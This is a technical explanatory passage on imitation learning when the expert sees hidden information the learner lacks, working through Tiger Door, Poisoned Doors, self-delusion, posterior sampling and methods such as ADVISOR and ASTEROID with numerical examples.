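*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes an imitator that follows the expert correctly as far as the fork, but then chooses either side with equal probability and reaches the goal in half of its attempts. Always taking the same side would do no better, because the goal is there only half the time.

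In the abstract tiger problem, listening is a separate action that the expert never takes. In the maze, the agent reaches the button with ordinary moves, which the expert also makes, but never to go to the button. The learner's whole loss comes from skipping this detour, because once it presses the button it can see the goal, the expert's labels no longer conflict, and it can copy them exactly.

Reinforcement learning can find that detour. In one test, Warrington and colleagues replaced the learner's images with a short list of numbers for the agent's own position and the positions of the goal and hazard. The goal and hazard values stayed at zero until the agent pressed the button. Reinforcement learning then reached the optimal return of 2 about as quickly as it trained an agent with full information, but it did not reach that return from images within the training budget.

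### What the button is worth

An agent that knew from the start where the goal was would earn 6, while one that guesses earns −54, so the value of information is 60. Pressing the button deducts 4 points, for a net gain of $60-4=56$. The one-move version gives the same value of information, $18-(-42)=60$, because the length of the route cancels out, leaving half the 120-point difference between reaching the goal and reaching the hazard.

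With so much at stake, a detour of up to thirty extra moves would be worthwhile. The agent would also need strong evidence to justify skipping the button. If it believes with probability $p$ that the goal is on the left, going left earns $120p-114$ on average, which exceeds 2 only when $p$ is above about 0.97.

These figures are for an agent that must choose one of the two ends. Suppose instead that it could refuse at the start and earn 0.

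| | Must choose | May refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward without looking | −54 | 0 |
| Value of information | 60 | 6 |
| Gain from the button, after its cost | 56 | 2 |
| Imitator's reward | −54 | −54 |

Pressing the button is still the best policy, but only by a small margin. If the detour took four extra moves instead of two, the penalty for it would be 8 and refusing would be better.

The option to refuse doesn't help the imitator, because the expert can always earn 6 and so never refuses, and the imitator copies it. The imitator still earns 56 less than the best policy, but 54 of that now comes from guessing when it could have refused, and only 2 from not pressing the button. So a large loss in a task with an informative action doesn't by itself show that the information was worth much.

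### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues designed Poisoned Doors as a task with no informative action. The agent faces $N$ doors. The first opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode, and gives a reward of 1. The other $N-1$ doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The agent gets no clue about which unlocked door gives 2, so its best policy is to learn the code and always open the first door.

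The expert knows which unlocked door pays 2 and always opens it. It never uses the coded door, which is a hedging action. The imitator therefore opens each unlocked door with probability $1/(N-1)$, and its expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\times2\;-\;\frac{N-2}{N-1}\times2\;=\;-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

The average payoff of an unlocked door is 0 with three doors, −0.67 with four and −1.6 with eleven, and it approaches −2 as $N$ grows. The coded door has a payoff of 1 however many doors there are. A loss function that made the learner settle on one unlocked door wouldn't help, because they all have the same average payoff.

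The experiment had four doors and a code of ten symbols, each with three possible values, giving 59,049 possible codes. A wrong code gave a reward of 0.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | −0.59 |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

As in the lava tasks, each score is the expected best of ten models with randomly chosen settings; each run lasted about 300,000 steps. The table shows the best method of each type. The imitation methods that used the expert's labels scored between −0.59 and −0.62, slightly better than the predicted −0.67. The difference may arise because taking the best of ten runs favours lucky ones.

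Reinforcement learning scores 0, the score for going to the coded door and entering a wrong code. This is better than guessing among the unlocked doors. Finding the correct code is much harder. If every attempt takes the full eleven steps (one to choose the door and ten to enter the code), 300,000 steps allow about 27,000 attempts, fewer than half the number of possible codes.

ADVISOR probably learned the code from the expert. It uses the expert's labels in situations the learner itself reaches, including after the learner has chosen the coded door. The correct symbols don't depend on which unlocked door is good, so the learner can predict them, and ADVISOR relies on imitation there. At the initial choice of door, the labels conflict, so it relies on reward instead. Consistent with this explanation, a variant of ADVISOR that learned from recorded expert trajectories, which never include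 the coded door, scored 0.

### When imitation is a bad starting point

Developers often train a policy by imitation first and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues argue that in Poisoned Doors this is worse than using reinforcement learning alone, because the learner must first unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors and then still has to find the code by chance.

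An untrained learner that picks among the four doors at random tries the coded door in a quarter of its episodes. If it also enters symbols at random, it finds the code about once in 236,000 episodes. If imitation has reduced the probability of choosing the coded door to 0.001, it finds the code about once in 59 million episodes. The learner also takes longer to learn even that a wrong code is better than a guess, because it tries the coded door only once in a thousand episodes.

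Weihs and colleagues tested three ways of following imitation with reinforcement learning, which scored −0.17, −0.45 and −0.5. A learner would average −0.17 if it chose the coded door about three-quarters of the time but never entered the right code. These scores suggest that reinforcement learning only partly undid what imitation had taught. Reinforcement learning from scratch did somewhat better, scoring 0, although it didn't find the code either.

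The effect on ADVISOR was much larger. Its score fell from 1 to −0.13 or −0.1, depending on which kind of imitation came first. A learner that no longer goes to the coded door rarely gets the labels it needs to learn the code.

Starting from imitation can also help a lot. On Lava Crossing with the lights on, imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for imitation alone and 0 for reinforcement learning alone. The imitator already reached the goal in most episodes, so reinforcement learning had rewards to learn from and only needed to correct occasional mistakes. In Poisoned Doors, however, imitation removes the action that the better policy needs.

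### A missing look and a missing hedge

As on Frozen Lake, the difference between the expert and the imitator comes partly from imitation and partly from the learner's lack of information.

| | Tiger Door | Poisoned Doors (four doors) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | 6 | 2 |
| Best policy for the learner | 2 | 1 |
| Imitator | −54 | −0.67 |
| Loss from missing information | 4 | 1 |
| Loss from imitation | 56 | 1.67 |

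If Tiger Door had no button and the agent had to choose an end, guessing would be the best policy and the imitator would lose nothing by copying the expert. In Poisoned Doors, the imitator loses 1.67 even though it had nothing to observe.

In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) produce the same contrast by changing the rewards in the tiger problem. In their first version, opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, opening the other gives 0, and listening subtracts 0.1. The imitator averages 0.5, while listening first averages 0.9. Their second version removes listening and raises the reward for opening the left door when it is safe to 2. The imitator still picks each door half the time and averages 0.75, but always opening the left door would average 1.

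Copying the expert's values instead of its actions would fix only the learner's failure to hedge. In Poisoned Doors, the coded door would score 1 and each unlocked door −0.67, so the learner would choose correctly, provided the expert knows the code. In Tiger Door, the expert gains nothing from the button, so at the start the direct route would score 6 and the detour to the button 2, and the learner would skip the button.

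The tasks also differ in how easily a learner can discover by trial and error what the expert does not demonstrate. A learner in Tiger Door can step on the button by accident and see the result immediately. In Poisoned Doors, it gets no reward for the safe option until it has entered all ten symbols correctly.

### Turning the fruit

In physical tasks, looking often requires moving a camera or an object. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a simulated task in which the teacher knows the exact positions of several boxes and reaches them without ever turning. The student has a camera with a narrow field of view and must keep turning to find the next box. Mammadov and colleagues include a similar test in which only the teacher knows which corner is the target, so the student has to explore.

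Vuorio and colleagues' fruit-picking robot, which lacks its human teachers' sense of touch, has the same problem. If it picks everything that looks ripe from one side, it may collect a lot of underripe fruit, so it should turn borderline fruit before deciding whether to pick it.

Suppose picking a ripe fruit scores 1, picking an unripe one scores −2, and leaving a fruit scores 0. Turning a fruit subtracts 0.1 from the score and shows for certain whether it is ripe. If a fruit is ripe with probability $p$, picking it immediately averages $3p-2$, while turning it first averages $p-0.1$. Turning is the best choice when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.95, so fruit in this range counts as borderline. At $p=0.6$, turning first averages 0.5, while a robot that imitates the human's decision picks the fruit 60% of the time without turning it and averages −0.12.

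This calculation requires a known penalty for turning a fruit. Vuorio and colleagues consider cases where nobody can specify the rewards, so the learner has to infer them from demonstrations, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner can infer from demonstrations that ripe fruit is desirable, but not how large the penalty for turning is, because people who judge ripeness by touch have no need to turn the fruit, however small or large the penalty.

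The classic tiger problem shows how much depends on this unknown cost. The table assumes a prize of 10, a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, listening that is right 85% of the time, no discounting, and a game that ends once a door is opened.

| Assumed cost of listening | Best policy | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Above 38.5 | Guess | 50% |
| 7.8 to 38.5 | Listen once | 85% |
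| 1.8 to 7.8 | Wait for a lead of two sounds | 97% |
| 0.3 to 1.8 | Wait for a lead of three sounds | 99.5% |

An informed expert opens the safe door immediately in every row, so its demonstrations are identical and cannot help the learner choose between these policies.

Vuorio and colleagues therefore add a *prior* over the penalty for exploration, a probability distribution that the designer chooses in advance. They express the reward for an exploratory step as a fraction $k$ of the largest reward in the task. In the tiger problem the largest reward is 10, so the true penalty of 1 for listening corresponds to $k=-0.1$. The method infers the other rewards from the demonstrations, then trains a policy that accounts for its own uncertainty.

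They first tested the method on the tiger problem, with ten random seeds. As the average value of $k$ rose, the agent listened longer and found the treasure more often. When $k$ averaged 1, listening seemed as rewarding as the treasure, and the agent never opened a door. Inverse reinforcement learning without the prior did not produce the right exploratory behaviour.

They then tested a larger maze with two doors, a listening action and a top-down image as input. With a suitable prior, the agent performed about as well as one trained on a reward function that Vuorio and colleagues had written by hand. Without the prior, it chose its first door at random. A range of middle values for $k$ worked about equally well, but values outside it made the agent explore too much or too little. The designer therefore doesn't need an exact estimate of the cost.

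Another experiment tested whether ignoring the hidden state also distorts the rewards that a learner infers. The expert could reach a reward by two routes, one of which carried a penalty. The hidden state determined whether the better route was open, and one of the two hidden states occurred 90% of the time. A method that ignored the hidden state failed to learn that the expert preferred the better route, and its policy didn't take that route even when it was open. A version that inferred the hidden state behind each demonstration produced a policy that matched one trained on the true rewards.

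In their exploration experiments, Vuorio and colleagues told the method in advance which states were exploratory, which they acknowledge may be a limiting assumption in harder problems. The designer of the fruit-picking robot, which was not part of their experiments, would likewise have to specify that turning a fruit is a safe way to inspect it and roughly how much time or effort that takes, because the human demonstrations show neither.

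## What the imitator does after its first guess

Most of the examples so far end with the imitator's first real choice. When a task lets it choose again, its next action depends on what it infers from the first attempt. If it infers wrongly, it may repeat its first guess forever, but an imitator that infers correctly can search quite well, although its expert never searches.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

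*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the wrong inference with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A learner uses many demonstrations to build a model that predicts which box the expert will open and what will be inside.

The model predicts well when the expert is the one opening boxes. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

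The learner then uses the same model to choose a box itself. Since both boxes have a probability of 0.5, it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates the model as it did when watching the expert, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1, which is wrong half the time. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, whereas the learner was guessing. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*.

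Correcting it means removing one factor from Bayes' rule. If $s$ is the hidden state, $a$ the learner's action and $o$ what it observes afterwards, the two updates are

$$\text{conditioning:}\quad P(s\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)\,P(o\mid s,a),$$

$$\text{intervening:}\quad P(s\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(s)\,P(o\mid s,a).$$

The notation $do(a)$, from research on causality, marks an action the agent chose itself, without knowing $s$. The intervening update leaves out $\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action. After the learner picks box 1 but before it opens the box, conditioning gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, while intervening leaves the probability at 0.5.

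A learner that is falsely certain has no reason to check. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and the learner can pay 1 to look inside box 1 before committing to it. With the correct belief, looking raises its expected reward from 5 to 10, so looking is worth 5. A learner that has conditioned on its own choice is already certain where the prize is, so it assigns zero value to looking. It would open the box without looking even if it calculated the value of information at every step.

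Finding the frog doesn't correct the learner either. In the conditioning formula, the frog rules out box 1 and the learner's own choice rules out box 2, so every hidden state has probability zero. The demonstrations contain no frogs, so training doesn't determine what the learner does next.

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the formula does give an answer, but a strange one. Ortega and colleagues show this with a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. In their example, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

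If the learner treats its own pull of an arm as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any one of the others, by $0.6/0.1=6$. A payout multiplies the odds by a further 3, and no payout divides them by 3, so even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each kind of update, with arm 1 as the best arm. Two of the three learners that conditioned on their own actions mostly pulled a wrong arm. One of them pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five payouts. Based on the payouts alone, arm 3 is about 20,000 times less likely than arm 1 to be the best. If the learner also counts its nineteen pulls as evidence, arm 3 becomes about 31 billion times more likely than arm 1 to be the best. The three learners that treated their actions as interventions all ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

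### How strong the feedback has to be

Engineers had already seen this problem in self-driving cars, where networks given a history of past actions tended to repeat the last steering or braking command. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls this *latching* and studies when it happens.

Another example is a bandit with five arms, one of which is correct. After each pull, the learner receives a signal of whether the arm was correct, and the signal is wrong with probability $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. The expert pulls a wrong arm with probability $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$. One learner averages the expert's actions over the conditioning posterior, as a behaviour cloner with memory would, and another averages them over the intervening posterior, as an on-policy imitator would.

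After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The cloning learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a small change in either error rate could change the result. When it failed, it kept pulling whichever arm it had chosen first and was right one time in five, no better than chance.

The two updates imply where this sudden change occurs. With $K$ arms and a signal that is right more often than not, the cloning learner can stay on a wrong arm forever if the expert's choice is stronger evidence than the signal:

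$$\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}}}{\epsilon_{\text{exp}}/(K-1)}\;>\;\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

With five arms and an expert that errs 20% of the time, the left side is 16, so the learner can latch if the signal is wrong more than one time in 17. If the expert errs 40% of the time, the left side falls to 6 and the limit rises to one time in seven. Cloning therefore tolerates a wider range of signal errors when the expert makes more mistakes, which fits what Swamy and colleagues observed.

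### Learning from its own attempts

A network can learn the intervening update without anyone computing a posterior. Ortega and colleagues describe a training scheme, nearly the same as DAgger, in which the learner acts on its own predictions and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches. Because the training histories contain the learner's own actions, the network doesn't learn to treat those actions as evidence.

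DAgger's designers had a different purpose, however, which was to stop small errors from compounding. A learner that could predict the expert perfectly would have little need for it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert knows something the learner doesn't, training without such labels produces the wrong update, no matter how large the network and dataset are.

Recorded demonstrations can't supply these labels. If the learner picks box 2 but the expert opened box 1 in the recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in box 2 that time. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning the right update from recordings alone as an open problem.

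Swamy and colleagues prove how much on-policy imitation can achieve when the history eventually reveals the hidden state. In their setting, the hidden state is fixed for a whole episode. They compare the average reward per step of the expert and the learner as episodes become very long. For on-policy methods such as DAgger, the difference is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{on}}\times H.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$ measures how far the learner's actions still differ from the expert's late in an episode, and $H$ is the largest loss in performance that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner eventually matches the expert and mistakes are recoverable, the difference goes to zero. For behaviour cloning, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including the first ones. This weaker bound can provably be tight. In some problems, the cloned policy's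 error on the expert's histories shrinks to zero, but the policy never recovers from its early mistakes.

The theorem concerns the long-run average, which a one-time loss doesn't affect. Suppose Tiger Door, the maze where a button reveals which end has the goal, keeps the same layout for several episodes. In the first episode, the imitator walks to one end without looking and earns −54 on average. After that it knows where the goal is and earns 6 per episode. An agent that presses the button in the first episode earns 2, then 6 per episode. The imitator therefore earns 56 less in total, which is 5.6 per episode over ten episodes and 0.56 over a hundred. The average loss approaches zero even though the imitator never presses the button.

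The theorem applies only if mistakes are recoverable and the history eventually reveals the hidden state under *every* policy the learner could choose. The first condition rules out a robot that sinks through the ice on its first attempt. The second would fail if the button were the only source of information about the maze, because an imitator that never pressed it would learn nothing about the maze, however long it continued.

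Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the learner could tell only whether it was running above or below the target. Giving a cloned policy its last five steps of history made it perform worse, as expected from latching, but the same history did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance. In a second task, the simulator revealed the target after 200 steps. Every method then predicted the expert's actions better, but the on-policy learners improved most. This evidence is modest, since it comes from two tasks with four training runs per method, but it agrees with the bandit results.

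### Searching by posterior sampling

With the intervening update, the averaged policy is equivalent to drawing one hidden state at random from the belief and then doing what the expert would do in that state, because each action has the same probability either way. This procedure is called *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, and statisticians have studied it as a method of exploration since the 1930s. Ortega and colleagues derive it from imitation in this way.

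Suppose there are $k$ closed doors with a prize behind one of them, each door is equally likely, and opening an empty door costs only time. The expert goes straight to the prize. The imitator opens a door at random. If it is empty, the belief drops that door, and the imitator chooses at random among the rest. The prize door is equally likely to come at any position in this order, so the average number of tries is

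$$\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{k}=\frac{k+1}{2}.$$

With $k$ doors, an imitator that forgets its earlier tries has a $1/k$ chance of finding the prize each time, so it needs $k$ tries on average. With ten doors, that is 10 tries, compared with 5.5 for a searcher that never repeats a door. A learner that keeps choosing its first door has a nine in ten chance of never finding the prize.

No strategy can average fewer than $(k+1)/2$ tries in this task, because each try can rule out only one door and all doors are equally likely to be correct. A perfect imitator therefore searches optimally, even though the expert it imitates never searches.

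When the doors are not equally likely to hide the prize, posterior sampling is no longer quite optimal. If the prize is behind the first of two doors with probability 0.9, the best policy always tries that door first and needs 1.1 tries on average. Posterior sampling tries the second door first a tenth of the time, so it needs 1.18 tries on average.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to behave this way. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) uses the type of network behind most language models. Each training example comes from a different task and contains a record of earlier interactions with that task, a current situation, and the best action in that situation as the label. The network learns to predict that action from the record and the situation.

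In the main bandit experiment, each task has five arms with average payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each payoff includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The records contain up to 500 pulls. Lee and colleagues generated those pulls at random, without regard to which arm was best, so the choices of arm carry no information about the answer and the network learns the intervening update.

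At test time, the network starts a new task with an empty record. It samples an arm from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record and predicts again. Its weights stay fixed. Its predictions are spread over all the arms at first and narrow as results come in. Nothing in the training objective rewards exploration, but Lee and colleagues report that the network explores about as well as algorithms designed to explore. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the network is equivalent to posterior sampling.

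The network can even explore better than the algorithm that produced its records. In some bandit problems, the payoffs of different arms are related, so one pull gives information about several arms. Lee and colleagues trained the network on records from an algorithm that ignored these relations. The network still learned to use the relations, because each training label was the arm that was actually best.

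DPT needs training records that cover the histories it will encounter later. Random pulls provide that coverage for a bandit with five arms, but a four-legged robot that moves its joints at random rarely gets near a hidden goal. When Poddar and colleagues tried DPT on such a task, its success rate was about zero.

### ASTEROID

Poddar and colleagues replace the random records with the student's own attempts. Their method, called ASTEROID, starts from a student that has only copied the expert and has no memory of earlier attempts. Round $k$ of training then has three steps:

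1. The student makes $k$ attempts at a task, using only its own observations, actions and rewards.
2. The expert, which sees the hidden state, performs the same task from the beginning.
3. The student trains to predict the expert's actions from the record of its own $k$ attempts and the expert's observations so far.

If the student has just found door A empty, the prize must be behind another door, so the expert opens another door in every demonstration that follows this history, even though it isn't searching in step 2. The student learns to try another door after a failure and to return to the same door after a success. With three doors, its chance of finding the prize is 1/3 on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second and 1 on the third, while a student without memory has a 1/3 chance on every attempt.

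When a task allows only one long attempt, the student acts for part of the episode, and the expert takes over from wherever the student ended up. The student learns to use its own history to predict the rest of the expert's path.

The theory measures *regret*, which is the total reward the student loses compared with an agent that knew the hidden state from the start. If the student's policy differs from posterior sampling by $\epsilon$ per episode on average, its regret over $K$ episodes is at most

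$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{PS}}(K)+O(\epsilon K),$$

where the first term is the regret of exact posterior sampling. For a student trained on a fixed set of histories, the second term can grow as $\epsilon K^2$, because errors compound as they do in behaviour cloning. If each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1, $\epsilon=0.01$ and there are ten episodes, the extra loss is at most 0.1 for on-policy training and 0.55 for training on a fixed set.

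The proof assumes that a wrong guess affects only the episode in which it happens, so it doesn't cover tasks where one mistake ruins later episodes. It also compares the student with posterior sampling, so a student can satisfy the bound and still do badly in a task where posterior sampling does badly.

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including gridworlds, mazes, object search in simulated homes and robot manipulation, mostly with three training runs each. They report about twice the return of the other methods for the same amount of exploration. On robot manipulation, ASTEROID needed up to about 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to find and pick up a cube using only touch and its memory of its own movements. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and the cloned policy about 48%.

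Another task was to find a peg and insert it into a hole using only a camera on the robot's wrist. ASTEROID succeeded in about 78% of attempts, while the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled the robot by writing short programs, succeeded in about 50%. Even with full information, the model succeeded in only about 65%, so part of its difficulty was controlling the arm.

They also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cube from a 10 by 2 centimetre strip of table. The arm had no camera or touch sensor. It could measure only its joint angles and how far its gripper had closed, so if the gripper closed completely, the cube was somewhere else. According to the project page, *Real-world Robot Manipulation*, ASTEROID succeeded in six of ten trials and the cloned policy in two of ten. Two equally good policies would differ by this much about one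 time in six, so the simulated results are stronger evidence.

### When DAgger does worse than cloning

Poddar and colleagues report that standard DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning on their tasks, even when it had access to the history, whereas Swamy and colleagues found that DAgger makes better use of history than cloning does. The apparent contradiction is explained by how long a learner has to wait for feedback.

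In the bandit of Swamy and colleagues, every pull brings a signal, so an attempt takes one step. The running tasks are similar, because the robot can tell at every step whether it is too fast or too slow. In the tasks of Poddar and colleagues, an attempt such as walking to a distant door may take dozens of steps. A DAgger learner draws a new guess at each step, so it may set off for one door, turn towards another and reach neither.

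The lighthouse corridor shows how large this effect can be. The goal is at one of the two ends, ten cells from the start, and the agent sees one cell in each direction. Suppose each attempt ends after ten steps, and the goal stays at the same end for the second attempt. An ideal learner of each type would reach the goal with these probabilities:

| Training method | First attempt | Second attempt |
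|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50% | 50% |
| DAgger | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| ASTEROID | 50% | 100% |

The cloned learner treats its own first step as evidence of where the goal is, a mistake called self-delusion, so it commits to that direction. This helps it until it reaches an empty end, but it doesn't learn from finding nothing there. The DAgger learner would learn from reaching an empty end, but it wanders so much that it almost never reaches either end. It gets to the goal on its first attempt only if it happens to move towards the goal nine times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

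ASTEROID combines the useful parts of both. The current attempt in its training data comes from the expert, so the student treats its own steps in that attempt as if the expert had taken them, and sticks to one guess. The earlier attempts come from the student, so it treats the actions in them as its own and learns only from the results. Within an attempt, the student is deluded in the way Ortega and colleagues warn about, but it corrects the mistake in the next one.

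Poddar and colleagues go too far in saying that DAgger's strategy is generally worse than naive cloning when part of the state is hidden. Their explanation holds when feedback comes only after the learner acts on the same guess for many steps. But if feedback comes at every step, the learner loses little by changing its guess each time, and latching onto its first guess is the greater danger.

### An action that reveals the answer

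Posterior sampling tries only actions that would be best in some possible hidden state. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives an example where this works badly. There are $K$ ordinary actions. Action $\theta$ always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$. This is never more than one half, so the extra action is never the best choice and posterior sampling never tries it. But its reward reveals $\theta$, so an agent that tries it once can choose the best action from then on.

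An expert who knows $\theta$ never takes the extra action, so by the support argument its imitator never does either. Posterior sampling is the same policy as the imitator's, so it never takes the extra action either. The imitator tries the ordinary actions one by one and makes $(K-1)/2$ mistakes on average. The table compares its expected regret with that of an agent that starts with the extra action.

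| Number of ordinary actions | Posterior sampling | Extra action first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 0.97 |

The extra action in this example gives some reward as well as information. With four or more ordinary actions, its expected reward is higher than that of any single guess, so part of the imitator's error is a failure to hedge. The problem remains if the extra action gives no reward and only reveals the answer. An agent that uses it then has a regret of exactly 1, which is less than the imitator's when there are four or more ordinary actions.

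In another example from Russo and Van Roy, the imitator ignores information it could gather without giving up any expected reward. One of $d$ items is valuable, and the agent may choose a single item or a group. A group that contains the valuable item gives a reward of 1 divided by the size of the group, and any other group gives nothing. A larger group is more likely to contain the item but gives a smaller reward, so every choice among the remaining candidates has the same expected reward. Choosing half of the candidates each time identifies the item in $\log_2 d$ steps, or ten for 1,024 items. An informed expert always chooses the valuable item alone, so its imitator tests one item at a time and needs about 512 tries on average.

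Russo and Van Roy propose *information-directed sampling*, which compares what an action is expected to lose now with how much it would reveal about the best action. It chooses the probabilities of the actions to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret of this step})^2}{\text{expected information about the best action}}.$$

In the first example, this rule picks the extra action immediately, and its regret no longer grows with the number of actions. In the second, it halves the group each time. To apply the rule, an agent needs a model of what each action would reveal, but the expert's action labels don't contain that information for actions the expert never takes.

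Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for ASTEROID. If the hidden information is available only through behaviour outside the expert's range, the student cannot reduce its uncertainty. They suggest training a second policy on top of the student to learn that behaviour.

An imitator that doesn't mistake its own actions for the expert's can learn from whatever it tries, so the claim that imitators never gather information is too broad. Such an imitator may search very well if failed attempts do little harm, but it never takes an action whose only use is to gather information. In the peg task, the robot sweeps its wrist camera across the table because the expert's arm also travels to wherever the peg is, and that movement brings the table into view. If the robot first had to turn on a light, as in the dark lava grids, a student trained with ASTEROID would keep searching in the dark.

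## How large the loss is in navigation, robotics and language models

In most realistic tasks, nobody can measure the loss from imitation exactly, because that requires computing the best policy that the learner's own observations allow. Researchers instead vary what the teacher knows, or compare an imitator with a learner trained on reward. These comparisons usually change something besides information, so the size of the loss is harder to estimate than in the tiger problem.

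### Teachers that see a little further

Weihs and colleagues varied the teacher's advantage in small steps, using a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse. The goal is in a random corner of a square grid. The student sees a few cells in every direction and knows its previous action. The teacher sees at least as far as the student and acts optimally given what it sees. For each pair of sight ranges, they trained 25 students on situations the students themselves reached, then timed each student over 200 episodes.

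Students typically came close to the best possible time when the teacher could see as far as they could, but took much longer when it could see only slightly further. The largest differences in range did not always produce the slowest students. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the situations a student trains on change with its behaviour.

The one-dimensional corridor suggests another reason, which is that the harm levels off. Suppose the corridor runs from −10 to 10, and the student sees one cell each way and remembers everything. The teacher sees $j$ cells and always sets off to the right. The student can copy it exactly until the teacher sees the right-hand end. From then on the teacher knows where the goal is, its labels conflict, and the student moves at random until it sees an end itself. The whole trip takes on average

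$$(10-j)+\big[9^2-(10-j)^2\big]+10$$

steps. The three terms are the walk the student can copy, the random wandering, and the average distance to the goal once an end is in view.

| Cells the teacher sees | Student's average steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 5 | 71 |
| 7 | 85 |
| 9 | 91 |

Raising the teacher's range from one cell to three adds 30 steps to the student's trip, while raising it from seven to nine adds only 6. A teacher that knows everything lengthens the trip no more than one with a range of nine.

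In the two-dimensional experiment, a single linear layer could represent every policy open to the students, so a weak network cannot explain their slowness. Weihs and colleagues also chose the learning rate to suit imitation. But imitation sometimes failed even when teacher and student saw equally far. With a range of five cells, only 52% of students came within 5% of the best time after 300,000 training steps. When students began training on the teacher's trajectories and gradually took control, the figure was 24% at that range and 8% at a range of seven cells. ADVISOR, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, succeeded in every run. Some of the slowness in the main experiment therefore comes from imitation training itself, and only the extra slowness relative to students with equally sighted teachers is evidence of an effect from missing information.

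### Reaching a point and finding an object

Weihs and colleagues also trained agents in realistic simulated homes. In *point navigation*, the agent receives the direction and distance to its goal at every step. In *object navigation*, it receives only the name of an object, such as a baseball bat, and must stop within a metre of one that it can see. Both agents use a colour camera. In both tasks, the teacher is a shortest-path algorithm that has the full map and labels situations the student reaches.

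The table gives the percentage of successful episodes and a score called SPL. SPL counts each success as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and each failure as zero.

| Training method | Point: success | Point: SPL | Object: success | Object: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.7 | 68.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 54.7 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
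| Fixed mixture of both | 78.2 | 71.5 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| ADVISOR | 88.2 | 77.1 | 29.9 | 14.1 |

Imitation nearly matches reinforcement learning at reaching a point, but succeeds less than half as often at finding an object. The averaging result predicts a difference of this kind. In point navigation, the student has no map but knows where the goal is, and the teacher usually moves towards the goal across open floor that the camera shows. In object navigation, two homes can look identical from the doorway even though the object is to the left in one and to the right in the other.

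The path lengths fit this explanation. In object navigation, the average efficiency of successful trips (SPL divided by the success rate) is 66% for the imitator and 41% for the reinforcement learning agent. The imitator seems to succeed mainly when it can walk fairly directly to the object, while the reinforcement learning agent also succeeds on trips that involve a search.

The best policy limited to the student's observations can score at least as high as any method that uses those observations. The imitator therefore falls at least 18 percentage points short of the best policy in object navigation. In point navigation it falls at least 11.5 points short, because ADVISOR reached 88.2%, so comparing imitation only with reinforcement learning understates the loss there.

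These figures don't isolate the effect of missing information. The two tasks use different simulators and rewards, and the point-navigation agents trained on half as many frames. Training one model could take a week on a graphics processor, so Weihs and colleagues took most settings from earlier work instead of tuning each method. The methods that use reward also optimise success more directly than imitation does, which could help them even if the teacher knew no more than the student.

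In a third task, imitating an informed teacher still worked better than reinforcement learning. Three simulated agents with limited sight had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and their teachers could see everything. Imitation scored −416.7, reinforcement learning −456.0 and ADVISOR −405.6, where higher is better. Averaging may have lowered the imitation score, but within the training budget, having to discover good behaviour without a teacher lowered the reinforcement learning score more.

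### Experts that have to search

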